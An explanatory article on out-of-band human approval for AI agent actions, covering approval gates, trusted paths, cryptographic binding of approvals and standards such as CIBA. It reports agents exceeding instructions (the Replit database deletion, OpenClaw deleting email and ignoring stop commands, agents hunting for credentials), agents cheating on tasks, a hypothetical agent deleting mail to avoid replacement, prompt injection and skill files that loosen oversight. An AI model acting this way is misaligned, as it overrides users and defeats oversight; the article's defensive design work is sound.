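# Out-of-band human approval for the actions of AI agents

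## What is an out-of-band approval?

An out-of-band approval is a person's yes or no to an action that an AI agent proposes, where the question, the answer and its enforcement all stay outside the text that the agent's language model reads and writes. An AI agent here is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, for example to read files, run commands, send email or move money. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many developers have a person confirm them first. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 let the user approve or reject individual operations while the agent runs. Systems that ask can still differ in where the question appears and in what stops the agent if nobody answers.

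### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. The harness does the rest of an agent's work. It is the ordinary software around the model that runs the model's tool calls and can refuse them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something, such as list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

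The context window is all the text the model reads when it chooses its next step. It contains the user's request alongside text such as a web page the agent has fetched, an error message and the model's own earlier words. The window has a fixed maximum size, and one request can set off hundreds of tool calls, so the harness sometimes has to replace older text with a summary.

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a mailbox. The model's first tool call might search for messages more than a year old. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the context window. The model then emits a second call, to delete 4,000 messages. No messages have been deleted yet, because the call is only a few lines of structured text until the harness acts on it.

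An approval gate belongs here. It is the point in the software where an action waits for a decision. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, describes a gate in which the software records the pending call and its arguments, then pauses before running the tool. If the person refuses, the loop usually continues. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. So the user who refuses the 4,000 deletions may well see a second proposal a few seconds later.

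### In-band and out-of-band

In-band approval exists only as text in the context window. The mailbox user writes "ask me before you delete anything". If the model follows this instruction, it asks, the user types yes, and the model emits the delete call. But the harness would have run that call without the exchange, because nothing in the software checks for it.

With out-of-band approval, the harness intercepts the model's delete call, asks the user directly, and runs the call only if the user approves. The model may read afterwards that the user agreed, but nothing the model writes can count as approval.

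Some engineers use "out-of-band" more strictly. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, applies the term only to an exchange on a separate web page, hidden from the client, which is the software on the agent's side of the connection. A form whose answers pass through the client is in-band, so a dialog box that the harness draws would be too. The looser definition, which only requires the exchange to stay outside the model's context window, suits agents better, because the model is the part that stray or hostile text can steer.

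### Four degrees of separation

The weakest arrangement is to tell the model to ask for approval. Developers often do this in a file of plain-language rules that the harness adds to the context window. Wang and colleagues say such rules depend on the model's compliance, which they call "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, similarly states that written instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows.

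In a well-known failure in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies, although the user had repeatedly declared a code freeze. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, points out that the freeze was only words, while the credentials were real. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to settings broad enough to give the agent write access to production data during a development task. The two explanations are compatible, because once the agent had that access, only the model's interpretation of an instruction protected the records.

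In a firmer arrangement, the harness shows a dialog in the window where the user is working. When Claude Code needs approval to run a shell command, the dialog shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and a question about whether to proceed. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop being asked about commands of that kind, or refuse. Anthropic builds rules into the harness that determine which calls bring up the dialog, and users can add to them. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans start with an automated reviewer, a separate model that decides most requests in place of a person.

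The dialog is structurally limited because its rules take effect inside the same program that runs the agent's tools, as the University of Vermont explains in its guidance on Claude Code, and a control on one path to a file does not automatically cover another. Likewise, a gate on the mail tool does not automatically cover other programs that can reach the same mail.

A third possibility is to send the request to a different device or account. The agent proposes the deletion on the user's laptop, and the question appears on the user's phone. The method predates today's agents. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard in which a person uses a service on one device and consents on another, often a smartphone. Its examples are a caller to a call centre, a customer at a bank counter and a shopper paying at a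 till. Auth0, which sells login software, now offers the same flow for AI agents, for uses such as buying stock through a chatbot. A talk at the MCP Dev Summit (2026) presented it as an alternative to giving agents broad, long-lived credentials in advance. The agent would instead ask for each permission when it needs it.

Companies can do this without phones. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a workflow that pauses and sends its request to a separate approval application. The reviewer uses only that application, which holds the credentials for resuming the workflow. AWS lists out-of-band approval among the stricter options for financial transactions, deletion of data and messages to outsiders. A separate account matters as much as a separate device. If the request to approve the mailbox clean-up were emailed to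 that same mailbox, the agent could read it and perhaps answer it.

The strongest arrangement moves the check to the service that holds the data. The mail server then rejects any deletion request without proof of approval, such as a token released when the user consents on their phone. Faults in the harness no longer matter much, nor do routes to the server that the harness doesn't monitor. The web-page exchange in the Model Context Protocol works this way. The client receives only confirmation that the user agreed to open the page, and the server itself checks whether the user has finished there before it returns a result.

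UT Austin's lecture gives a practical reason for going this far. A program that publishes grades through a university's course system sends its request over the network, and the harness never applies its permission rules to that request. Developers of such programs have to code their own check that a person accepted one exact effect. A token that let its holder manage the user's mailbox for an hour would prove that the user had agreed to something, but it would also cover many deletions the user never saw. Binding, which ties each approval to one exact action, prevents this.

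A companion lecture from UT Austin separates what an agent can access from when it must ask for approval. When the service itself checks for approval, the two are nearly the same, since the agent cannot access the mail until someone approves. The drawback is that the service's owner has to build the check, because a user can install a different harness but cannot add a rule to someone else's mail server.

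### What the model can still influence

When only a written instruction tells the agent to ask for approval, the model influences whether the question appears, how it is worded, and how the reply is interpreted. With a dialog, a second device or a check at the service, the model cannot give the approval itself, as long as the agent has no tool that can access the approver's account or the settings of the approval gate.

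The model still chooses the action, and often much of what the approver reads. In the second-device flow, as the login-software company WorkOS describes it, the requesting side supplies the message that appears on the approver's screen. If the model writes that message, it can describe 4,000 deletions as "tidy up old newsletters", and a check at the mail server would not help, because the user did approve.

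Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, describes one response to this problem. The company's automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the bare tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. A human approver could in principle work from the same record, but would lose explanations that are usually true and often useful.

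### Why an agent proposes a harmful action

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and illustrates them with incidents from an internal log. The first is overeagerness, where the model pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would have approved. In one case, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of code), and the agent issued a command to delete them from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on a local machine. In another, an agent that met a login error began to search configuration files for other credentials. In the mailbox, the equivalent would be an agent that removes the newsletters as asked and then empties the archive as well. Such overreach is hard to spot because it resembles sensible problem-solving.

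An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it may treat a shared resource as a test copy, or delete a mail folder without realizing that a whole team relies on it. The line between honest mistakes and overeagerness is not very sharp. Anthropic's log includes a case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches. Anthropic counts this as overeagerness, though it could as easily be called a mistake.

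In a prompt injection, an adversary plants text in material the agent reads to steer it away from the user's task. A mailbox is an obvious place to do this, since anyone who knows the address can send text there. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about agent security, treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems and worries more about prompt injection.

The last cause is a goal of the model's own, which neither the user nor an attacker gave it. For example, an agent might delete a message about its planned replacement in order to stay in use. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice in its own models, though it evaluates every model for it before release.

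Anthropic argues that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. That seems right for the gate, because a deletion it holds does not run, whatever caused the request. But the approver's job depends on the cause. To recognise overreach or a mistake, the approver needs to know what the user wanted and what the target really is. Under prompt injection, or with a model that has its own goal, the approver also has reason to distrust the explanation that comes with the request.

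### Catch rate and false refusal

A gate that holds every harmful action for review still prevents none of them if the reviewer approves them all. Judging a reviewer, human or automated, takes two measurements. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Anthropic measured both rates for two versions of its automated reviewer. One was a fast filter alone, and the other added a slower second check of whatever the filter had flagged. The table compares them with two imaginary reviewers.

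| Reviewer | Catch rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% |
| Fast filter alone | 93.4% | 8.5% |
| Fast filter, then second look | 83% | 0.4% |

Comparing the reviewers in the table requires both catch rate and false refusals. The reviewer that refuses everything has the best catch rate, but no agent could work under it, and the one that approves everything has the fewest false refusals.

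The choice between the two real versions is less clear and depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that 10,000 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones reach the gate. The filter alone would stop about nine of the harmful requests, along with 850 harmless ones. With the second look, the reviewer would stop about eight harmful requests and 40 harmless ones. Anthropic chose the second look, accepting a few more misses for far fewer interruptions. Someone guarding an irreplaceable archive might prefer the filter alone. The catch rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, so a single case moves the figure by almost two percentage points.

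Neither measurement can be worked out from how often people approve requests. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of the permission requests in Claude Code. If 3% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would a reviewer who refused three harmless requests in every hundred and approved all the harmful ones. Measuring the catch rate requires showing reviewers requests known to be harmful and counting the refusals. Anthropic did this in a study with 1,053 paid testers, who refused 13.6% of the planted commands. The automated reviewer blocked 89%, which, as Willison pointed out, still lets 11% through.

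## Why keep the approval outside what the model reads?

An agent can lose a rule about approval that exists only in its context window, just as it can lose any other text there. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described an incident that she attributed to such a loss. She had given OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, access to her email. According to the post that Willison reproduced, she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting mail anyway. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there. Landymore, in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes the agent's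 later statement that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

Yue blamed compaction, the summarising of older text when the context window is nearly full. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the summary lost her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this explanation to her, and there is some reason to doubt it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a follow-up in which she said she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, might have missed one, and hadn't figured that part out. When she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply suggests the instruction may not have been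 lost, but her question may have put it back into the model's context, and a model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence.

The agent also told Yue that it had now saved a hard rule in its memory to get explicit approval first. Like her stop messages, that rule would be more text for the model to read. If the harness had held every command that could delete her mail until she approved it, she would not have needed to stop anything, because the deletions she clearly opposed would not have run.

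### What summaries leave out

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on the incident. The researchers gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, asked it to suggest deletions, and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the harness compacted it, and a scripted message prompted the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

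The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted mail in 30. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing (37%). Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found much the same pattern in 1,323 episodes with seven models. Agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when the summary had dropped it, and never when the summary had kept it.

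An agent can break an instruction even when the text is still in its context. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session they describe in detail, the summary had also recast the task as deleting promotional mail and spam. A model that reads such a summary is given a task that conflicts with the rule against acting.

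Summaries seem especially prone to drop this kind of rule. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) extracted 269 constraints that users had stated in 44 real sessions with coding agents, and checked whether the next summary kept them. The summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can continue without "ask me first". It can also recover what it was building by re-reading its files, but the user's rule may not be written down anywhere else.

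An obvious fix is to store the rules separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model pick out the constraints in the user's messages and append them to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints. On test questions with two possible answers, it raised compliance from about 54%, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96%. The method takes little effort and is worth using, but the model still reads the rule and decides whether to follow it. It fails around one time in twenty, which is tolerable for a formatting preference but too often for a rule that protects an archive.

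### Instructions that other people wrote

Even if a rule survives intact, other text in the context window can weaken its effect. Much of that text now comes from agent skills, which are reusable instruction files that an agent loads when a task matches their description. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched these files for lines that loosen human oversight, such as instructions to proceed without approval.

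They started with 3.8 million skill files from public GitHub repositories and narrowed them to 1.53 million distinct skills in English. They split each skill into sentences, bullet points, table cells and lines of code, then used 36 search patterns, for phrases such as "without asking", to find 1.37 million candidate lines. Search patterns alone cannot show what a line does, because "Push without confirmation" loosens oversight in a list of steps but tightens it under the heading "Never". So Sanko labelled or reviewed 2,097 lines by hand, and a language model independently coded 1,000 of them. The two researchers then used labelled lines to train a detector that classified the rest.

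Some 88,000 skills (5.8%) contained at least one line that loosens oversight. Lines that tighten it were more common, appearing in 16.9% of skills. Among the loosening lines in the hand-labelled sample, 70.1% applied unconditionally rather than only in limited settings such as automated tests. The most common types switched off a command's own confirmation prompts, told the agent not to ask the user, or told it not to stop.

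In a test on 400 held-out lines, the detector found 61% of the loosening lines, and 70% of the lines it flagged really were loosening. Because it misses more lines than it wrongly flags, the one-in-seventeen figure is more likely too low than too high. Sanko and Tian estimate from a check of 250 random skills that the search patterns catch about a third of all loosening lines, with an uncertainty range of 14% to 75%.

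Most of these lines look like conveniences, and Sanko and Tian saw no sign of an intent to harm. A skill's author may have had good reason to skip a confirmation in one project, but every copy of the file carries that line to users with different data and risks. Such lines also tend to appear where a mistake would do more harm. Skills that run shell code, install packages or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening line, compared with other skills that had the same amount of oversight language. The study measured the contents of skills, so how often agents obey such lines is still unknown.

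Sanko and Tian distinguish checkpoints that the harness enforces from checkpoints that exist only as instructions. A line in a skill can remove an instruction-only checkpoint, but it can at most steer the agent around an enforced one, by a route the checkpoint doesn't cover. Suppose the mailbox user has written "ask me before you delete anything" and an installed skill contains "proceed without asking". The model has to choose between the two instructions, and the user may not know the second exists. A checkpoint in the harness holds the deletion whichever instruction the model follows.

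### The trusted path

Computer security had a version of this problem long before language models. A program that can draw on the screen can display a convincing fake login window, and a program that can generate clicks may be able to answer a question meant for the user. The US government's National Computer Security Center addressed this in its criteria for evaluating secure systems. According to Chokhani (1992), the Center published the criteria in 1983, and a revised version, known as the Orange Book, became a Defense Department standard in 1985.

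The standard addressed this problem with a trusted path. The glossary in *Orange Book Preamble* defines this as a mechanism by which a person at a terminal communicates directly with the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that enforce the security policy. Only the person or the trusted base can activate the path, and untrusted software cannot imitate it. The standard required the path for logging in and, in more secure classes of system, also for other sensitive moments, such as a change in a user's security level.

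*Processing trusted commands in trusted and untrusted environments*, a patent by Zurko, Casey and colleagues (2005), applies the idea to individual actions. Untrusted code interprets the user's command and passes it to the trusted base, which shows the user what it is about to do and asks for confirmation. With a language model in place of the untrusted code, this is very close to an approval gate. However, the user in the patent typed the command and can compare it with what appears on the screen, while someone supervising an agent has usually stated only a goal and must judge whether an action they never asked for serves it.

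Millions of people have used a trusted path in Windows. Since Windows Vista, User Account Control has asked the user for consent before a program can get administrator rights. According to Russinovich's *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control*, a Windows service starts a separate consent program, which takes a picture of the screen, dims it, and switches to a second desktop that ordinary programs cannot access. The dialog appears there, on top of the dimmed picture, so malicious software in the user's account cannot change what it looks like. Microsoft's *User Account Control* adds that this "secure desktop" protects against faked input.

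A malicious program can still imitate the whole scene. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* explains that clicking Yes on an imitation consent dialog gives the program no rights, because the click never reaches the part of Windows that grants them. Likewise, a model's statement that the user has approved an action does not release it if the harness is holding it. An imitation that asks for a password can still collect it, so Russinovich recommends a setting that makes the user press Ctrl+Alt+Delete first, a key combination that malicious software can neither intercept nor simulate.

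The glossary also requires the enforcing part of a system to mediate every access, resist modification, and be simple enough for someone to verify in practice that it is correct. A sentence in the context window fails all three requirements, since the harness can run a tool call without consulting it, a summary can rewrite it, and nobody can verify in advance how a model will interpret it. An approval gate can be much harder to modify and much easier to verify, but making it mediate every access is more difficult because of the other routes to the same mail.

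### A genuine approval can still be a bad one

Russinovich points out that the consent dialog identifies the program that will receive administrator rights but does not show what the program will do with them. A program may therefore cause damage even with the user's consent. He calls these consent requests conveniences and warns readers not to treat them as security boundaries.

An approval has integrity if the right person gave it and the decision still holds when the action runs. Keeping the approval outside the context window protects that integrity, as long as the approval covers one exact action and the agent has no other way to perform it. Summarizing the context cannot erase the decision, and a skill or planted email cannot supply it. This does not improve the quality of the approval, which depends on whether the person had good reason to say yes.

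Yue's case was a failure of integrity, because her judgement was sound but had no effect on what the agent did. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the opposite failure in an experiment where people supervised a simulated agent. In the group that wrote standing rules, the agent took 148 actions beyond the user's request, and a person had approved 133 of them when asked. A more secure channel would not have prevented those 133 actions, since it would have delivered the same approvals.

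The agent's choice of proposals also limits what a good approver can achieve. If an agent asks to delete 4,000 messages, it could instead have proposed archiving them or deleting only the 600 largest, but a dialog with two buttons doesn't show the approver either alternative. Moving the question out of the conversation can make this worse, because a user who gets a phone notification may see only one line of text, whereas in the chat they could ask why and see what led up to the request. A design can reduce this problem by giving the approver access to the conversation without counting anything in it as an answer.

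### Will better models simply ask?

One could object that out-of-band approval is a temporary fix for weak models. On this view, a well-trained model would keep track of what the user wanted and request confirmation before consequential actions, so a separate gate would only add delay.

Some evidence supports this objection. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating and counted how many rules each summary left out. On average, summaries left out 2.73 of the three rules for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since surpassed all of these and may well leave out fewer. Chen's result also supports the objection, since agents in that study never broke a rule that remained in the summary.

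But 0.51 is still above zero, and the losses build up because each summary starts from the last one. On average across the models, the first summary was missing about one rule and the tenth about two. Models can also break rules that are still in view. Salle and colleagues found that cheating in their runs began before the first compaction, when the rules were still there in full.

Making a model follow instructions more faithfully also does nothing to stop it from following an instruction to skip approval. If the user deliberately installed a skill that contains "proceed without approval", an obedient model has a fair reason to proceed. Training can teach it to rank the user's own words above a skill's, which would help when the two conflict openly, but less when the user never mentioned approval because they assumed the agent would ask.

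Small failure rates also matter more as agents take more actions. If a model has a 99.9% chance of asking for approval before each deletion, and its lapses are independent, the chance that it skips at least one request over 1,000 deletions is about 63%. After compaction, the lapses probably aren't independent, because an agent that has lost the rule can skip the request for every later deletion. Yue believed she was watching this happen.

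Users also can't easily predict how reliable the model will be. Yue's agent behaved well on a small inbox for weeks, but she could learn almost nothing from that about how it would behave on a large one. She could have tested an approval gate by letting the agent propose one deletion, leaving the request unanswered and checking that the message was still there. The gate would run the same code at the thousandth deletion as at the first, whatever had happened to the context window.

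The objection is strongest for actions that nobody thought to list. A gate holds only the kinds of tool call that someone chose in advance, and a user who lets the agent answer routine customer email has set the harness not to hold those messages. If one reply would commit the user to a refund they never discussed, the harness lets it through like any other reply. A model with good judgement could notice the difference and ask the user first.

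## How does a request reach a person and come back?

An approval gate has to carry a question from the harness to a person and bring the answer back to the exact action it concerns. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions that an approval must meet to protect anything: a compromised agent must be unable to produce it, and it must cover exactly the action that runs. Keeping the approval outside the context window mostly meets the first condition. The second takes more work, because the gate must intercept the call, resolve it to exact arguments, store the paused task, notify the approver, authenticate the answer, check that nothing has changed, run the action once and log the result.

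Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent, and a finance manager must approve any refund above $500. The agent reads a complaint about a damaged sofa and proposes to refund $4,200.

### From tool call to request

The sequence starts when the harness receives the model's tool call and holds it. In Agent Step-Up (ASU), a reference design by Kodathala and colleagues, a gateway on a separate machine holds the credentials for the payment service, so a call that bypasses the gateway has no credentials to log in with.

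Next, the gate resolves the call to exact arguments. Models often write calls whose effect depends on when they run. For example, "Delete all messages older than a year" may match 4,000 messages when the user approves it and 4,100 a week later. The harness can run the search first and replace it with a list of 4,000 message numbers, which stays the same however long the user takes to respond. File paths also need to be resolved, because a path can contain a link to another folder. Kodathala and colleagues cite a report of approved actions that followed such a link to a location the dialog had not shown.

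The gate must also write each call in a standard form. Two programs may order or space the same arguments differently, and a later comparison would then treat identical refunds as different. ASU converts the call to a single canonical form using a published scheme for structured data, and leaves out the agent's explanation.

The manager may take a minute or a weekend to answer, so the harness stores the paused task. Cloudflare offers a version of this pause that can last for months without keeping the agent running. In its version for agents that write code, the system reruns the same code from the start after approval. It fills in the results of completed calls from a log, carries out the approved call and continues. Without stored state, a restart during the wait would lose the task. The agent might then begin again and propose a slightly different refund, since a model doesn't always produce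 the same output twice, and a poorly designed gate could apply the manager's approval to the new proposal.

A service can also pause without storing anything. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server answers the first call with a request for more input and a block of data describing the paused request. The client returns that block unchanged when it retries the call. Because the block passes through the agent's side, the server has to treat it as possibly altered by an attacker. If the block affects what the agent may do, the server must protect it cryptographically and reject any altered copy. The specification recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request in the block. It also warns that these measures do not guarantee single use, so a server that requires one-time approval has to keep some record.

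The gate should notify the approver only at this point. AWS recommends saving the full context first, including the data behind the proposal and its likely consequences, so that the approver can open it straight from the notification. The gate should take the recipient from the shop's refund rule, because if the model fills in that field, it can determine who reviews its proposal.

The gate also needs a limit on how many requests it sends, or an agent stuck in a loop could bury one important request under fifty trivial ones. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the frameworks that run an agent's loop. They could measure the effect of a flood of requests in seven of them, and none of those seven limited it within a run.

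### Checking who answered

An approval needs proof of who sent it. In Cloudflare's sample code, the approval page passes the approver's name as plain text ("admin"), which a working system would have to replace with an identity from a login. The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from relying on a user identity supplied by the client unless they verify it. Kodathala and colleagues describe a red-team exercise in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, then accepted it from the person who had requested the reset, even though that person was not the agent's owner.

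A passkey gives stronger proof. It is a pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public. In ASU the private key stays on the approver's phone, which uses it to sign a challenge from the gate. Producing the signature requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can verify it.

In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, using a phone for approval had no measurable benefit over a dialog that trusted code displayed on the agent's own machine. The phone should matter more if an attacker takes over that machine, because the attacker could then tamper with the dialog.

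Another weakness of passkeys is that the phone signs the challenge without displaying it, so the approver sees only what the approval page shows. Thieves stole $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 after employees signed what their screens showed as a legitimate transfer, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* and the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

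### Binding the answer to one action

At this point the gate has proof that the finance manager approved something. A simple formula for binding that approval to the $4,200 refund has two lines:

> h = SHA-256(tool, arguments, version of the target, approver, expiry time, single-use number)
>
> approval = Sign(approver's private key, h)

SHA-256 is a hash function that turns any amount of data into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one digit of the data produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. The approver's device signs the fingerprint h. The executor is the program that will send the refund. Just before sending it, the executor recomputes the fingerprint from the call it is about to run and checks the signature against the result.

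The tool and arguments specify the action. The shop's order system raises the target's version number whenever someone changes the order, so the approval lapses if the order changes. Including the approver's identity stops one person's approval from counting as another's, which matters when the shop requires approval from two people. The expiry time limits how long an approval can be used. The single-use number, often called a nonce, distinguishes this refund from an otherwise identical one.

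Suppose the refund is for order 7316, now at version 12, and goes to the card the customer paid with. The manager approves it at 2:50 pm, and the approval expires at 3:10. At 2:55 the amount changes to $42,000, perhaps because a colleague mistyped it while editing the draft, or because the agent followed text planted in the customer's next message. The executor computes the fingerprint for $42,000, finds that the manager's signature does not match it, and sends no money. If the approval had covered only "the refund on order 7316", the signature would still have been valid and the executor would have paid out $42,000.

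| After the manager approves $4,200 | What the executor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | The fingerprint matches and the number is unused | Pays $4,200 |
| The amount becomes $42,000 | The fingerprint differs | Refuses |
| The amount becomes $2,400 | The fingerprint differs | Refuses |
| A colleague refunds part of the order by hand | The order is at version 13, so the fingerprint differs | Refuses |
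| The agent submits the same refund twice | The number has already served once | Refuses the second |
| The refund reaches the executor at 3:20 | The approval has expired | Refuses |

The executor refuses $2,400 even though a manager who accepts $4,200 would probably accept less, because it has no way to determine which changes an approver would accept. A smaller refund might break a promise to the customer. ASU also lets the approver sign a grant that leaves a named field open within a bound, such as any amount up to $4,200, for a limited number of uses and until a set time.

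When the gate and the executor are the same program, that program can run the call it stored and ignore anything the agent sends later. ASU does this and also collects a signature. The signature is worth collecting when a separate service carries out the action, or when an auditor must later verify the approval without trusting the gate.

Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU in 27,108 scripted trials and on 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. ASU stopped attempts to swap the action, reuse an approval or extend a grant, all of which succeeded every time against approvals with no binding. They also used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove the binding and single-use properties. The proofs rest on three stated assumptions, and the further claim that the approver saw the action holds only if the approval page displays it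 accurately. Current runtimes offer weaker protection. In four of the eight runtimes whose binding the researchers could measure, the surrounding software could still change the action after approval.

Some toolkits loosen the binding on purpose. The open-source toolkit in Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* lets developers offer "trust" as an answer alongside "yes". A "trust" answer allows the agent to call the same tool for the rest of the session without asking again. Someone who answers "trust" when asked about deleting a few temporary files therefore also approves the deletion of any other file the tool can reach during that session. The option is off by default, and developers can exclude particular tools from it.

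### Running the action once and keeping a record

The executor can mark the single-use number as used either before it attempts the action or after the action succeeds. Suppose it waits for success, and the connection drops after it sends a refund but before the payment company replies. It will then try again and may pay the customer twice. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a system that marks an approval as used before the tool runs, so a failed attempt also uses it up. The worst result is then that the refund never goes out and a manager has to approve it again. Many payment companies offer a more convenient solution, in which the executor attaches the same number to every attempt and the company ignores repeats.

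Agenra also gives each result its own identity and ties approval to that specific result. If a person approves sending a summary, the approval no longer works once the agent edits the summary or regenerates it with identical wording. This would be excessive for a refund, where two requests for $4,200 to the same card are interchangeable. It makes more sense where the source of a text matters as well as its wording.

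For the log, AWS lists the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation to someone else. Cloudflare's sample log records who decided, when and why, but identifies the action only by the paused workflow's number, so an auditor would have to find the refund amount elsewhere. Cloudflare calls the log immutable, but it is an ordinary database table that any code with write access could change. If the shop keeps no log, or one that the agent can edit, nobody can later tell an approved refund from one that bypassed approval.

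Signatures make a log more credible because an outsider can check them. None of the ten runtimes in Kodathala and colleagues' audit produced an approval record that a third party could verify. Even in a perfect record, a signature proves that the holder of a key authorised something, but not that the person understood and intended the specific effect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the intent gap, and more cryptography cannot close it.

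### What the existing standards cover

CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), the standard for requesting approval on a second device, handles the notification and the return of the answer. Fernandez and colleagues published it as a final OpenID Foundation specification in September 2021. Some vendors give it an RFC number, the label for documents in the main series of internet standards. WorkOS's *How to add human approval to async AI agent actions* (2026) calls it RFC 9126, but that is a different specification, about how software submits authorization requests.

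In CIBA, the shop's software sends a login server a request that identifies the manager. The server replies with a hard-to-guess request number and its lifetime, which is 120 seconds in the specification's example, and contacts the manager's phone. The software then checks for an answer every few seconds or waits for the server to notify it. If the manager consents, the software receives an access token, and the request number stops working.

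CIBA has an optional, somewhat misleadingly named "binding message", a short text or code that appears on both devices so that the person can see that the two belong together. It need not mention an amount. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, makes the message mandatory when people share identity details and requires a readable statement of purpose. WorkOS recommends stating the exact action, and its example describes a $240 refund to a numbered order. But in that example the software requests only a general permission to write payments. The amount appears only in the message, so the payment service could not use the permission to detect a changed amount.

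*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396; Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) fills this gap. It lets software ask for permission with a structured description of what it wants to do, such as pay €123.50 to "Merchant A" at a given account number. The login server uses these details to ask the person for consent and attaches them to the token, and the login server and the payment service enforce them together. The specification allows the same descriptions inside a CIBA request, so the two standards can together carry the refund's amount and recipient from the manager's phone to the payment service.

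Each service still has to work out how to compare two descriptions, because field meanings differ between services and the specification offers no general method. A token also normally works until it expires, so the payment service has to record that this one has already been used for a refund. And an agent that connects to an unfamiliar service may not know which details the service requires. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard way for the service to report that a request lacks details and what to add.

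The Model Context Protocol introduced its web-page exchange, called URL mode, in November 2025 and kept it in the July 2026 version. Before opening the page, the client must show the user the full address and get their consent. It must open the page so that neither the client nor the model can see the page or what the user enters. The server must verify that the person who opens the page is the one who started the request, because someone else could get the link. The service determines what the page shows and how tightly it binds the answer.

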